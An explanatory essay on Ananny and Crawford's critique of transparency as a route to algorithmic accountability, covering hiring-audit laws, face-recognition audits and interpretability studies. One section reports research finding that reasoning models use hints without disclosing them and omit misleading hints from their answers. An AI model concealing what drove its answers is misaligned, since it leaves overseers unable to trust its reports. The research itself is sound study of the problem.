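# "Seeing without knowing": Ananny and Crawford on the limits of transparency

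## What the paper argues and the reasoning it attacks

*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is a journal article about the limits of transparency as a way of controlling computer systems that make or shape decisions about people. Ananny is a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, and Crawford was then a researcher at Microsoft. The article appeared online on 13 December 2016, and *New Media & Society* printed it in March 2018 (volume 20, issue 3, pages 973 to 989). Ananny and Crawford argue that showing people the inside of such a system does not by itself make anyone answerable for what the system does. They call simply looking inside "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", though not useless.

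The argument depends on distinguishing several terms. Disclosure is the act of releasing information about a system, whether or not anyone understands or uses it. Accountability is a relation between people in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. The transparency ideal is the belief that seeing inside a system gives people the knowledge to govern it and hold it accountable. An algorithmic system here includes code and data as well as the people, institutions and practices that build, run and use them.

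### The demand to open the black box

The article responded to a wave of demands for transparency from around 2015. The best-known statement of them came from the law professor Frank Pasquale. His book *The Black Box Society* (2015) used "black box" in two senses: the recorder in an aeroplane, and a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hidden. He argued that internet and finance companies record people in minute detail while hiding their own methods behind passwords, trade secrecy law and deliberate obfuscation. For example, a bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the borrower will never learn exactly how the agency calculated the score.

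Campaigners and officials also took up algorithmic transparency. In December 2015 Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, told a UNESCO audience that knowing how the algorithm works is "a fundamental right, a human right" (EPIC, 2015). Earlier that year the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had announced a new research office whose remit included algorithmic transparency, according to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation* (2015).

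### The chain of reasoning

Ananny and Crawford reduce the transparency ideal to a short chain of reasoning in which observation produces insight, and insight creates the knowledge people need to govern a system and hold it accountable. In *Towards platform observability* (2020), the media scholar Bernhard Rieder and the political scientist Jeanette Hofmann restate the chain in a regulator's terms, as running from disclosure to visibility, then to insight, and then to effective regulatory judgement.

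The step from observation to insight assumes that if the credit agency published its formula, Pasquale's borrower could see what the score does just by reading the factors and weights. But a weight on postcodes may look harmless until someone compares it with a map of where ethnic minorities live, which the formula doesn't include.

Turning insight into usable knowledge requires a willing and able audience. Ananny and Crawford describe this assumption in the words of two scholars of organisations, Lars Christensen and George Cheney: audiences are "competent, involved, and able to comprehend". To make use of an agency's formula, the borrower needs time, some knowledge of statistics, and probably a rival agency's formula for comparison.

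The last link, from knowledge to accountability, holds only if exposure changes the agency's conduct. For that, the agency must fear shame, a regulator or the loss of customers. If it fears none of them, the borrower can fully understand the score and still pay the higher interest rate. Accountability can also fail when a regulator has the power to punish the agency but can't understand the information it sends.

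The belief is much older than computers. Ananny and Crawford, drawing on the political scientist Christopher Hood, trace its modern form to the Enlightenment hope that people could understand society by methods like those of natural science. Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act of 1766 gave publishers a legal right of access to government records. In the 1790s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham championed "inspective architectures", buildings that kept their occupants in view, on the principle that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". New York City's eighteenth-century "lantern laws" required enslaved people to carry lamps after dark unless a white person accompanied them.

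The Swedish law let subjects scrutinize their rulers, while the lantern laws made the people with the least power visible for the benefit of those with the most. Who is held accountable depends on who can act on what they see. The Swedish pattern spread in the twentieth century, at least on paper. Ananny and Crawford list the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, nutrition labels, environmental impact reports and published hospital death rates as examples. So disclosure was already a familiar tool when the public began to worry about algorithms.

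### Truth, assemblages and looking "across"

Ananny and Crawford argue that this chain of reasoning rests on the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a statement is true when it matches a fact. When people apply this theory to a credit score or a news feed, they argue, it encourages them to think that there is one true description of the system's inner workings and that an observer gets closer to it by collecting more facts.

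Ananny and Crawford oppose this view with pragmatism, the philosophical tradition of William James, who held that ideas become true so far as they help people "get into satisfactory relation with other parts of our experience". On this account, people learn what a system is by trying it, watching what it does in its surroundings and arguing over what they find. Reading the source code is one of many ways to do this. Ananny and Crawford acknowledge that critics accuse pragmatism of relativism, and that seeing a system's inner workings can bring insight and prompt further investigation.

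Ananny and Crawford also draw on science and technology studies, a field that examines how technical work happens in practice. From it they take the word assemblage, meaning a network of people and things, none of which explains the whole on its own. Work-scheduling software is a good example. danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, discussed it in *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (boyd, 2016), a talk given at the European Parliament on 7 November 2016, five weeks before the article appeared. In boyd's account, retailers tell programmers to maximise efficiency by spreading labour out as much as possible, and the resulting software gives employees scattered hours and double shifts without sleep. Someone who read the code would find a program doing what its makers wanted. The harm comes from the goal and from the employees' inability to change it.

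This is roughly what Ananny and Crawford mean by looking "across" a system and not only inside it. The observer follows the relations among the retailer, the software firm, the managers and the staff, and treats the program as one participant. Even locating the inside can be hard, and Rieder and Hofmann cite the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who found that employees of quite small companies struggled to say exactly where "the algorithm" was. Ananny and Crawford accept that it "may be necessary to access code to hold a system accountable", but they write that seeing it is not enough.

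The article's best-known part is a list of ten limitations, which its authors offer as the most common and entrenched ones and not as a complete set. In their order, transparency

1. can be disconnected from power
2. can be harmful
3. can intentionally occlude
4. can create false binaries (all secret or all open)
5. can invoke neoliberal models of agency (leaving oversight to individuals)
6. does not necessarily build trust
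7. entails professional boundary work (experts guarding their territory)
8. can privilege seeing over understanding
9. has technical limitations
10. has temporal limitations

### Does the conclusion need the philosophy?

Other writers reached the same conclusion without a theory of truth. boyd told the Parliament that "algorithmic transparency creates false hope", and offered as evidence the Heartbleed bug, a flaw in OpenSSL, the security code that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The flaw remained in public code from 2011 until 2014, even though everyone agreed on what the code should do and many businesses had reason to want it right. The example is weaker than it looks, because someone did eventually find the flaw in code that anyone could read. boyd's point about Facebook's News Feed is better. The feed ranks items for each person by comparing that person's data with everyone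 else's, so people can learn little from the ranking code without the data, and releasing the data would violate users' privacy.

The philosopher Paul de Laat also raised practical objections. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017), he asked whether full transparency could restore accountability, and weighed against it the loss of privacy, the risk that people would game a published algorithm, and the harm to companies' competitive position. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni had earlier argued that transparency can only complement regulation, because citizens lack the time and resources to demand and analyse the data themselves. *SoK* (2023), a survey of logging technologies meant to increase transparency, repeats Etzioni's argument and extends the doubt to black-box computer systems.

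Someone who holds the correspondence theory of truth can accept all of this. A retailer's choice of goal for its scheduling software is a fact like any other, and looking across the system is a way to collect more such facts. Some of Ananny and Crawford's own examples even seem to depend on the view they reject. They describe engineers who had total access to a photo-tagging system and could not say where its errors arose, and the example is persuasive only if the errors did arise somewhere. The transparency ideal fails in assuming that people who have the facts will understand them and be able to use them, and one can reject that assumption without rejecting the correspondence theory.

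Pragmatism lets Ananny and Crawford argue for a stronger thesis. If every description of a system depends on the purposes and tools of the people describing it, then even unlimited disclosure to tireless experts would not yield a single definitive account of how the system works. That may be right, but it is much more contestable than the claim about accountability, which does not depend on pragmatism.

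Most of the ten limitations describe what transparency *can* do or fail to do, which does not prove that it is always insufficient for accountability. That universal claim follows more directly from what accountability means. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson treats accountability as a social practice, and publishing a document is not yet a practice of judging anyone. The survey of logging technologies notes that in countries without effective accountability rules, transparency can help people bypass corrupt official audits, but even there someone has to act on the disclosed information.

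Engineers often use "accountability" differently from social scientists. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, contrasts the two senses. For social scientists, accountability means an ordinary person's ability to hold an institution responsible. In the technical sense, it means a system's capacity to trace and justify its decisions and assign responsibility for them, so a thoroughly documented system is already largely accountable. Some of the disagreement over transparency is therefore about which kind of accountability people want.

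### Does anyone hold the ideal?

If transparency is insufficient almost by definition, it is fair to ask who thought otherwise. None of the four people Ananny and Crawford name as examples of the current emphasis on algorithmic transparency held that disclosure was enough. The four are Pasquale, the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos, and two FTC officials, Julie Brill and Ashkan Soltani.

The strong form of the transparency ideal is close to a straw man as a description of what Pasquale, Diakopoulos, Brill and Soltani believed. Pasquale called transparency "an interim step on the road to intelligibility", and Rieder and Hofmann note that he prefers the broader idea of intelligibility. He warned that firms answer disclosure rules with more complexity, and suggested that transactions too complicated to explain to outsiders should perhaps not exist. Diakopoulos, in *Accountability in Algorithmic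 Decision-making*, wrote that transparency "can be a mechanism that facilitates accountability" but thought full release of source code "overkill" in many if not most cases. He preferred published error rates and a legal right for the public to run test data through government algorithms. Brill (2015), in *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*, said that "transparency is not the whole answer; consumers cannot do this themselves". Soltani told International Business Times, in *FTC Chief Technologist Ashkan Soltani On Algorithmic Transparency*, that companies need not hand over their code and that "accountability" might have been the better term.

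Stronger versions did circulate. In October 2016 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said that "the algorithms must be made public" so that interested citizens could learn what influences their behaviour online, according to the translation in The Local's *Merkel* (2016). *The Fight Against Filter Bubbles Needs to Start Offline* (2016), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports her asking only that algorithms "be more transparent". Such slogans, Rotenberg's included, are poor evidence of anyone's considered view. An official could also support transparency and recognise its limits in the same speech. The FTC keynote address *Transparency, Trust, and Consumer Protection in a Complex World* (2015) includes the lawyer Louis Brandeis's famous line about sunlight as a disinfectant, but also warns that individuals will not suddenly become able to peer into decision-making engines.

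Nicole Dewandre, an adviser at the European Commission, took a middle position on Pasquale. In *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, she granted that he knows the critique of transparency well, but she found traces of the ideal of transparency in his imagery. He compares the relation between companies and the public to a one-way mirror, which suggests that the remedy is clear glass. She also objected to his reliance on watchdogs, which leaves citizens with the work of monitoring firms that ought to behave better anyway.

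The best reply to the straw-man charge comes from laws more than from authors. Rieder and Hofmann found in 2020 that most regulatory proposals still treated transparency as simply a matter of disclosure. Transparency was the principal means of European Union rules on dealings between platforms and businesses, and a guiding principle of a US bill, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act. Germany's State Media Treaty required platforms to disclose their criteria for ranking and recommendation in a form "easily perceivable, directly reachable, and permanently available". A legislator can vote for such a rule without believing the chain of reasoning the paper attacks, but if nobody has the job of reading the criteria and acting on them, the rule works only if that reasoning is right. The proposals also drew on explainability, which means giving people understandable reasons for what a model does,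 though, and more rarely on audits, which are structured examinations of whether a system meets a standard. Rieder and Hofmann instead propose observability, their term for lasting conditions and access that let outsiders study a platform's behaviour over time.

Researchers have since mostly accepted the criticism. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) credits Ananny and Crawford with showing that transparency, which earlier work had often seen as a solution, is not enough on its own. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) repeats their charge that the ideal "falsely equates seeing with knowing". *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which assesses how open the developers of large AI models are, lists boyd's and Ananny and Crawford's objections among the salient critiques of transparency. It calls transparency a prerequisite for public accountability, a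 much weaker claim than calling it a guarantee.

Public administration has been slower. Some governments now keep algorithm registers, public lists of the automated systems they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) finds that these registers cannot provide meaningful accountability while it is unclear who is meant to use them, what those people need to know and what the transparency is for.

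## Why disclosure may not produce understanding

Five of Ananny and Crawford's ten limitations concern the step from seeing a system to understanding it: occlusion, boundary work, valuing seeing over understanding, technical limits and limits of time. The other five mostly concern what people can do once they understand. Ananny and Crawford do not divide the limitations this way, and the division is imperfect because a company that buries facts on purpose is also exercising power.

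### Burying and guarding information

Ananny and Crawford give an example of how disclosure can bury information. An organisation that has to share its records prints them all, so someone must search hundreds of reams of paper to find anything incriminating. The communication scholars Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi use the term strategic opacity for cases where people with a legal duty to disclose deliberately release so much that readers use up their time on trivia. Inadvertent opacity has the same result but is unintended. Outsiders often can't tell whether the opacity is deliberate, and the reading takes just as long either way.

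The format of the records makes a large difference. If the organisation had released a searchable file, a computer could have gone through it in seconds. But a searchable file helps only people who know what to search for.

In discussing boundary work, Ananny and Crawford argue that professionals are reluctant to show outsiders how much of their work depends on tacit knowledge, because outsiders might then doubt that the official rules control that work. Science advisers can use a show of openness to establish their authority. Drug and tobacco companies have exploited the scientific norm of sharing data, using public information to keep producing alternative explanations for their products' effects.

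In each of these examples, outsiders have the information but depend on an expert with a stake in the matter to tell them what it means. None of the examples involves software, though, and the tobacco case is about the misuse of other people's openness.

### Seeing, explaining and keeping up

Ananny and Crawford draw mainly on education for evidence that seeing differs from understanding. Friedrich Froebel, who invented the kindergarten, gave children physical objects to teach them how complex patterns arise from simple parts. Seymour Papert's programming language LOGO let children build models of complex systems and watch them run. Mitchel Resnick's computational construction kits deliberately hide some mechanisms so that children can experiment with others, which suggests that hiding some parts can even help people learn. These examples fit Ananny and Crawford's pragmatist view that people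 learn by trying things out.

Ananny and Crawford's main example of a technical limit is Google's photo app, which in 2015 labelled pictures of Black people "gorillas". Google's own engineers could not trace the system's errors. It had earlier labelled people of all races as dogs, which casts doubt on the common presumption that Google had trained it on too few Black faces. Knowing the design had not been enough for the engineers, so publishing it would probably not have helped the public much. A user had found the fault without any inside access, by looking at the labels on his own photos.

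Some facts may never exist in a form that anyone could disclose. Diakopoulos pointed out that a program could compute a proxy for race and hold it in memory only briefly, so a freedom of information request would not uncover it.

Even a complete disclosure can go out of date. Ananny and Crawford write that the source code, training data and test data together would give only a snapshot of a system, because many systems keep learning from new data while their interfaces, settings and users also change. Someone who wants to know why a system made a decision last March needs the version that was running then.

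### A published spam filter

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, whose work Ananny and Crawford cite, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Virginia Tech's *Algorithms That Make You Think* (2019) summarises two of them as deliberate secrecy and readers' lack of technical skill. The third comes from the way machine learning works at scale, and it remains even when everything is disclosed to a skilled reader. Spam filters are one of Burrell's examples.

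Suppose an email company publishes its whole spam filter on Monday, a list of 20,000 words with a weight for each. The filter starts from a fixed value, adds the weight of every listed word in a message, and sends the message to the spam folder if the total is above zero. During the week spammers start writing about meetings, and on Friday the company retrains the filter. One message reads "Free tickets, meeting Thursday".

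| | Monday's filter | Friday's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| free | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| tickets | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| meeting | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Thursday | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | −1.2 (inbox) | +0.6 (spam) |

Someone who reads Monday's list can work out exactly what Monday's filter does with any message. They can also check whether a word is on the list, sort the words by weight, and find which change would get a blocked message through.

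The list doesn't give the filter's error rate, because the rate depends on the mail people send. For the same reason, the reader can't tell whether the filter blocks more genuine mail from a food charity, which has good reason to write "free", than from a bank. To find out, someone would have to run real messages through the filter.

Even a single weight is hard to interpret. If "free" and "tickets" nearly always appear together, training could just as well have given them weights of +1.7 and 0, with almost no change in what the filter blocks. So the +0.5 weight on "tickets" doesn't measure how suspicious the word is.

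By Friday the published list gives the wrong answer for this message. If the company keeps every dated version and records which one handled each message, the sender can still reconstruct the decision, so the limit of time is mostly a record-keeping problem here. Some people have proposed continuous observation, which is a more ambitious remedy. The problem is harder to fix when the system is a platform whose behaviour also depends on millions of users.

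### Experiments with clear and black-box models

Ananny and Crawford ran no experiments on whether people who see inside a model understand it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The 3,800 participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

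Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side using a simple statistical model. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's workings and the rest saw a black box. Everyone saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. The transparent two-feature model was short enough to memorise: $350,000 per bathroom, plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

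In the first experiment participants practised on ten flats and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured

- simulation error, the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at it
- deviation, the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate
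- prediction error, the gap between the actual price and the participant's own estimate.

The last two flats tested whether participants would notice when the formula was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,516,000, which the researchers were confident was far too much. A participant who spotted the mistake would give a much lower estimate, so here a large deviation from the formula's price was a good sign.

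People with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, and the largest gap between groups in average error in these guesses was $129,000. But on ordinary flats, people with this model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following it would have made them more accurate. The largest gap between groups in error when predicting prices was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

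On the three-bathroom flat, clear models made people worse at catching the mistake. People with the clear two-feature model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's rounded $1.5 million, while people with black-box models gave estimates further from the model's. The effect was modest. Judging from the reported test statistics, the clear and black-box groups differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about a third in the second and fourth.

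| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did clear models make people worse at catching the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature models only; half the participants saw a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no with it |

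Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, since the harm disappeared when people had studied the flat beforehand or when a message pointed out the problem. A result from an unplanned analysis also fits. People who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including people who saw no coefficients.

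The experiments don't show that transparency is useless, or that it would harm a professional. The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, the models were all simple and linear, and the only task was pricing flats. The researchers found the traps by looking at the coefficients, which showed that the model put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. So the disclosure that hindered participants in pricing flats helped the researchers find a fault. But the paper also cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools for interpreting models.

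### The explainability debate

Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, one of the researchers on the flat-price experiments, later helped bring Ananny and Crawford's argument into the debate on explaining large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) cite the phrase "seeing without knowing" and warn that if people don't understand the information or can't use it for their own ends, transparency loses its purpose and, worse, can give them a false sense of power. They accept Ananny and Crawford's criticism by redefining transparency as enabling the relevant people to form an appropriate understanding of a system. By that definition, the published spam filter is hardly transparent.

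By 2023 there was more evidence that disclosure may not produce understanding. Liao and Vaughan describe a wave of studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system's wrong answers, partly because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was trustworthy. Disclosure could also fail because of confusion among the people doing it. When Liao, Vaughan and their collaborators asked practitioners to document a dataset, the practitioners were unsure how much detail to give or who would read it, and some were unsure what counted as a dataset. But Liao, Vaughan and other collaborators also found that explanations tailored to what the recipient wanted to know were easier to process and helped people detect errors. The failures are therefore partly due to design, and better explanations can reduce them.

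In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk examines how explanations of government algorithms change the balance of power between citizens, officials and AI experts. Pamuk argues that these explanations can leave citizens more dependent, a problem that better design would not obviously solve.

Counterfactual explanations, a popular kind, tell people what would have to change for them to get a different decision. For Friday's spam filter, one would be "Drop the word 'free' and your message will arrive." This is useful to the sender, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the filter should penalise the word. In Pamuk's main example, a child protection agency tells parents what they must do to keep their child, which might mean giving up alcohol or moving house. This shows the parents how to get the outcome they want, but it also gives the state power over how they live.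 The parents have to take the advice on authority, because a counterfactual leaves out the reasons for the decision.

Fuller disclosure creates another kind of dependence. Engineers often explain a black box by building a simpler surrogate model that imitates it, and someone has to decide which features the surrogate should copy closely. Most citizens can't interpret the result, so experts select and translate it for them. Pamuk notes that these experts often come from the companies that built the system, and that nobody has a clear way to hold them to account. Ananny and Crawford described professions guarding knowledge they already had, whereas Pamuk argues that disclosure itself creates new gatekeepers.

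Pamuk accepts that transparency can help citizens contest decisions, especially compared with total secrecy. People depend on experts in medicine and accounting too, and this often works because they can get a second opinion from someone with different interests. The argument is strongest where the only people who can read the disclosure work for the company that made it.

### Can builders explain their systems now?

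Ananny and Crawford wrote in 2016 that "system builders themselves are often unable to explain how a complex system works". Many language models now write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which looks like an explanation. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If it were always faithful, anyone could read it to see why a model answered as it did.

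Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when models trained to reason at length rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time, though such models are still more faithful than others. Users may see even less than researchers do, because models often mention a misleading hint in their reasoning text and then leave it out of the answer, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

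*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a more direct test on 16 models. The researchers deleted one step of the written reasoning and counted that step as necessary if the answer changed. They also gave the model a single step alone to see whether it would produce the same answer. For o4-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, between 74% and 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and a single step was almost never enough. On the sixth task, medical questions, only 24% were necessary. In most of the general-purpose models, the researchers could usually remove a step without changing the answer.

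Researchers have also found models that keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. Faithfulness therefore varies with both the task and the model, as *Lie to Me* (2026) also concludes, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether to believe a given piece of reasoning.

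These results support the 2016 claim in its original, hedged form. Builders of large models can read pages of fluent reasoning and still not know why the model gave its answer. But they can do more than the Google Photos engineers apparently could, because they can now test whether a particular hint or step affected the answer. They change something and watch the result, much as children do with Resnick's construction kits. Some outsiders can run the hint test too, since it requires only the ability to question the model and read its reasoning.

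### Models simple enough to read

The strongest reply to the technical limit is that organisations often don't need a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions they should use inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow, instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. An example is a scoring system that adds a few points for each of a handful of facts about a patient or defendant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite Rudin's work with Berk Ustun among the evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones.

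Where such a model is accurate enough, it largely overcomes the technical limit, because an engineer can trace a bad score to the points that produced it. It also needs no surrogate, so Pamuk's worry about who decides what the surrogate should copy does not arise. But complex models tend to do better on images and language, so a points system would not have helped Google label photos, and no existing points system can do the work of a chatbot.

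An interpretable model does less against the other limits. The clear models in the flat-price experiments were the kind Rudin recommends, and they made people worse at catching a large mistake. Eight visible coefficients were too many for most participants to use well. The spam filter is also a simple sum, but it has 20,000 terms, and a reader has to keep up with the changes when the company retrains it. Even a short and stable scoring system does not show how people chose the data and the goal. An interpretable model makes it much easier for competent people to find a fault if they have the time and a reason to look.

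## Why understanding may not produce accountability

A person who finds a fault in a system still needs some way to make its owners answer for it. Ananny and Crawford address this problem in their discussion of transparency's limitations concerning power, harm, false binaries, individual burden and trust.

### Disclosure without power

Ananny and Crawford cite data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, as an industry that may be immune to shame. The industry has so far withstood calls for transparency, partly because people often can't trace a piece of information back to its source once it enters the market. Someone who finds a false record about themselves may have nobody to confront. Ananny and Crawford also warn that if corruption continues after everyone knows about it, the public may just become more cynical.

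Data brokers are an awkward example because they have mostly avoided disclosure. They show that an industry can resist demands for transparency, but not what would happen if it had to comply. New York City's law on hiring software is a better test because it got at least some employers to disclose information.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. An employer that uses a tool covered by the law to hire or promote people must

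- hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities
- post a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also tell candidates how to ask for a different selection process. The employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

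The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women reach the next stage, so the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

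Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could run the same software on the same applicants, and only one would have to audit it.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. Wright and colleagues had already found nineteen reports after one month, five of them from software vendors that the law doesn't cover. The city keeps no central list, so every count includes only what researchers could find.

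| Search | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, pilot | First month of the law | 19 reports (14 from employers, 5 from vendors) |
| Wright and colleagues, 391 employers | October to November 2023 | 18 employers with audit reports, 13 with notices |
| Gerchick and colleagues, all audits they could find | July 2023 to November 2024 | 44 reports covering 116 audits |

For the search of 391 employers, 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Fourteen of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York had posted an audit.

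These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided the law doesn't cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term null compliance for cases like this, where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

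Wright and colleagues suspect that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, violate the 0.8 rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The missing audits are weak evidence for Ananny and Crawford, because nobody can act on information they never received. If anything, they suggest that disclosure has some power, since employers have little reason to hide a harmless number. A low ratio could help a private lawyer or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, build a case. Local Law 144's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues think lawyers may advise employers that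 breaking the local law is safer.

### What the published audits achieved

The audits that employers did publish are a more direct test of Ananny and Crawford's argument, and they had little measurable effect. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, the law requires nothing of an employer whose audit finds a disparity. None of the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply.

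The published figures can also mislead. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8 once applicants whose sex or race the employer didn't know were taken into account. Suppose that in their example another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and ten of them reached the next stage. The official ratio for women would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would be about 0.71 if all 40 were women and about 0.93 if all were men. Auditors can't narrow this range by guessing people's sex or race, because, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules forbid it.

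Another problem is that audits of scoring tools report how many people in each group scored above the median. That figure is little help in judging an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for acting on the audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers and so has some interest in stressing the risk, describes the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. Applicants could not easily pursue complaints either, since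 the law gives them no right to sue, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department.

The information was public, and officials had the duty to read it and the power to impose fines, but they missed most of the potential problems. This supports Ananny and Crawford's point that disclosure needs institutions able to use it. It also suggests a fairly ordinary remedy, and the department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

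The law may have done some good that the published audits don't show. Wright and colleagues heard from one employer that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. They think the law is most likely to change the industry by forcing employers to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. But with so many audits missing and no central archive, researchers can't tell whether discrimination has gone up or down.

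### When naming companies worked

Publicity has sometimes changed what companies do. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. It named the companies and showed that their software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) used the same photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, to test new versions of the software from the three companies named in the first audit, IBM, Microsoft and Face++. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

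All three named companies had released updates within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by between 5.72 and 8.3 points. The other two companies still had large disparities:

| Company | Overall error rate | Error rate on darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

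The study was not a controlled experiment. The first audit had not tested Amazon and Kairos, so their figures don't show whether they had improved. The named companies might have updated their software anyway, and a better score on one public set of photographs doesn't guarantee better results elsewhere. Even so, the named companies improved quickly, and most for the group that the first audit had publicised.

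Amazon and Kairos could also have read the first audit and checked their own software for the same fault. They still lagged behind the companies it named, which suggests that being named mattered, not only the publication of the problem.

Other conditions probably helped, although the study can't separate their effects. The audit named the companies that built the software and could fix it, whereas Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, most of which lease their tools from vendors. Every company faced the same test, so customers and journalists could compare them. The fault was also easy to understand.

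This is evidence that exposure can change a powerful company's conduct. The researchers didn't have to see inside the software to find the fault. They submitted photographs and counted the wrong answers, which fits Ananny and Crawford's remark that looking inside is "sometimes unnecessary". The result is also only part of accountability, since the companies corrected the fault without having to justify themselves to anyone with authority over them.

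Naming companies has had less lasting success in getting them to disclose more. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall may come from the new companies and indicators added to the index. But companies can also stop disclosing what they disclose voluntarily, and a public ranking did not prevent this.

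### The burden on individuals

Ananny and Crawford argue that the transparency ideal is based on a marketplace model of oversight, in which individuals find information about a system, interpret it, compare alternatives and choose well. They call this model "a persistent fiction" and associate it with neoliberal states that hand oversight to individuals.

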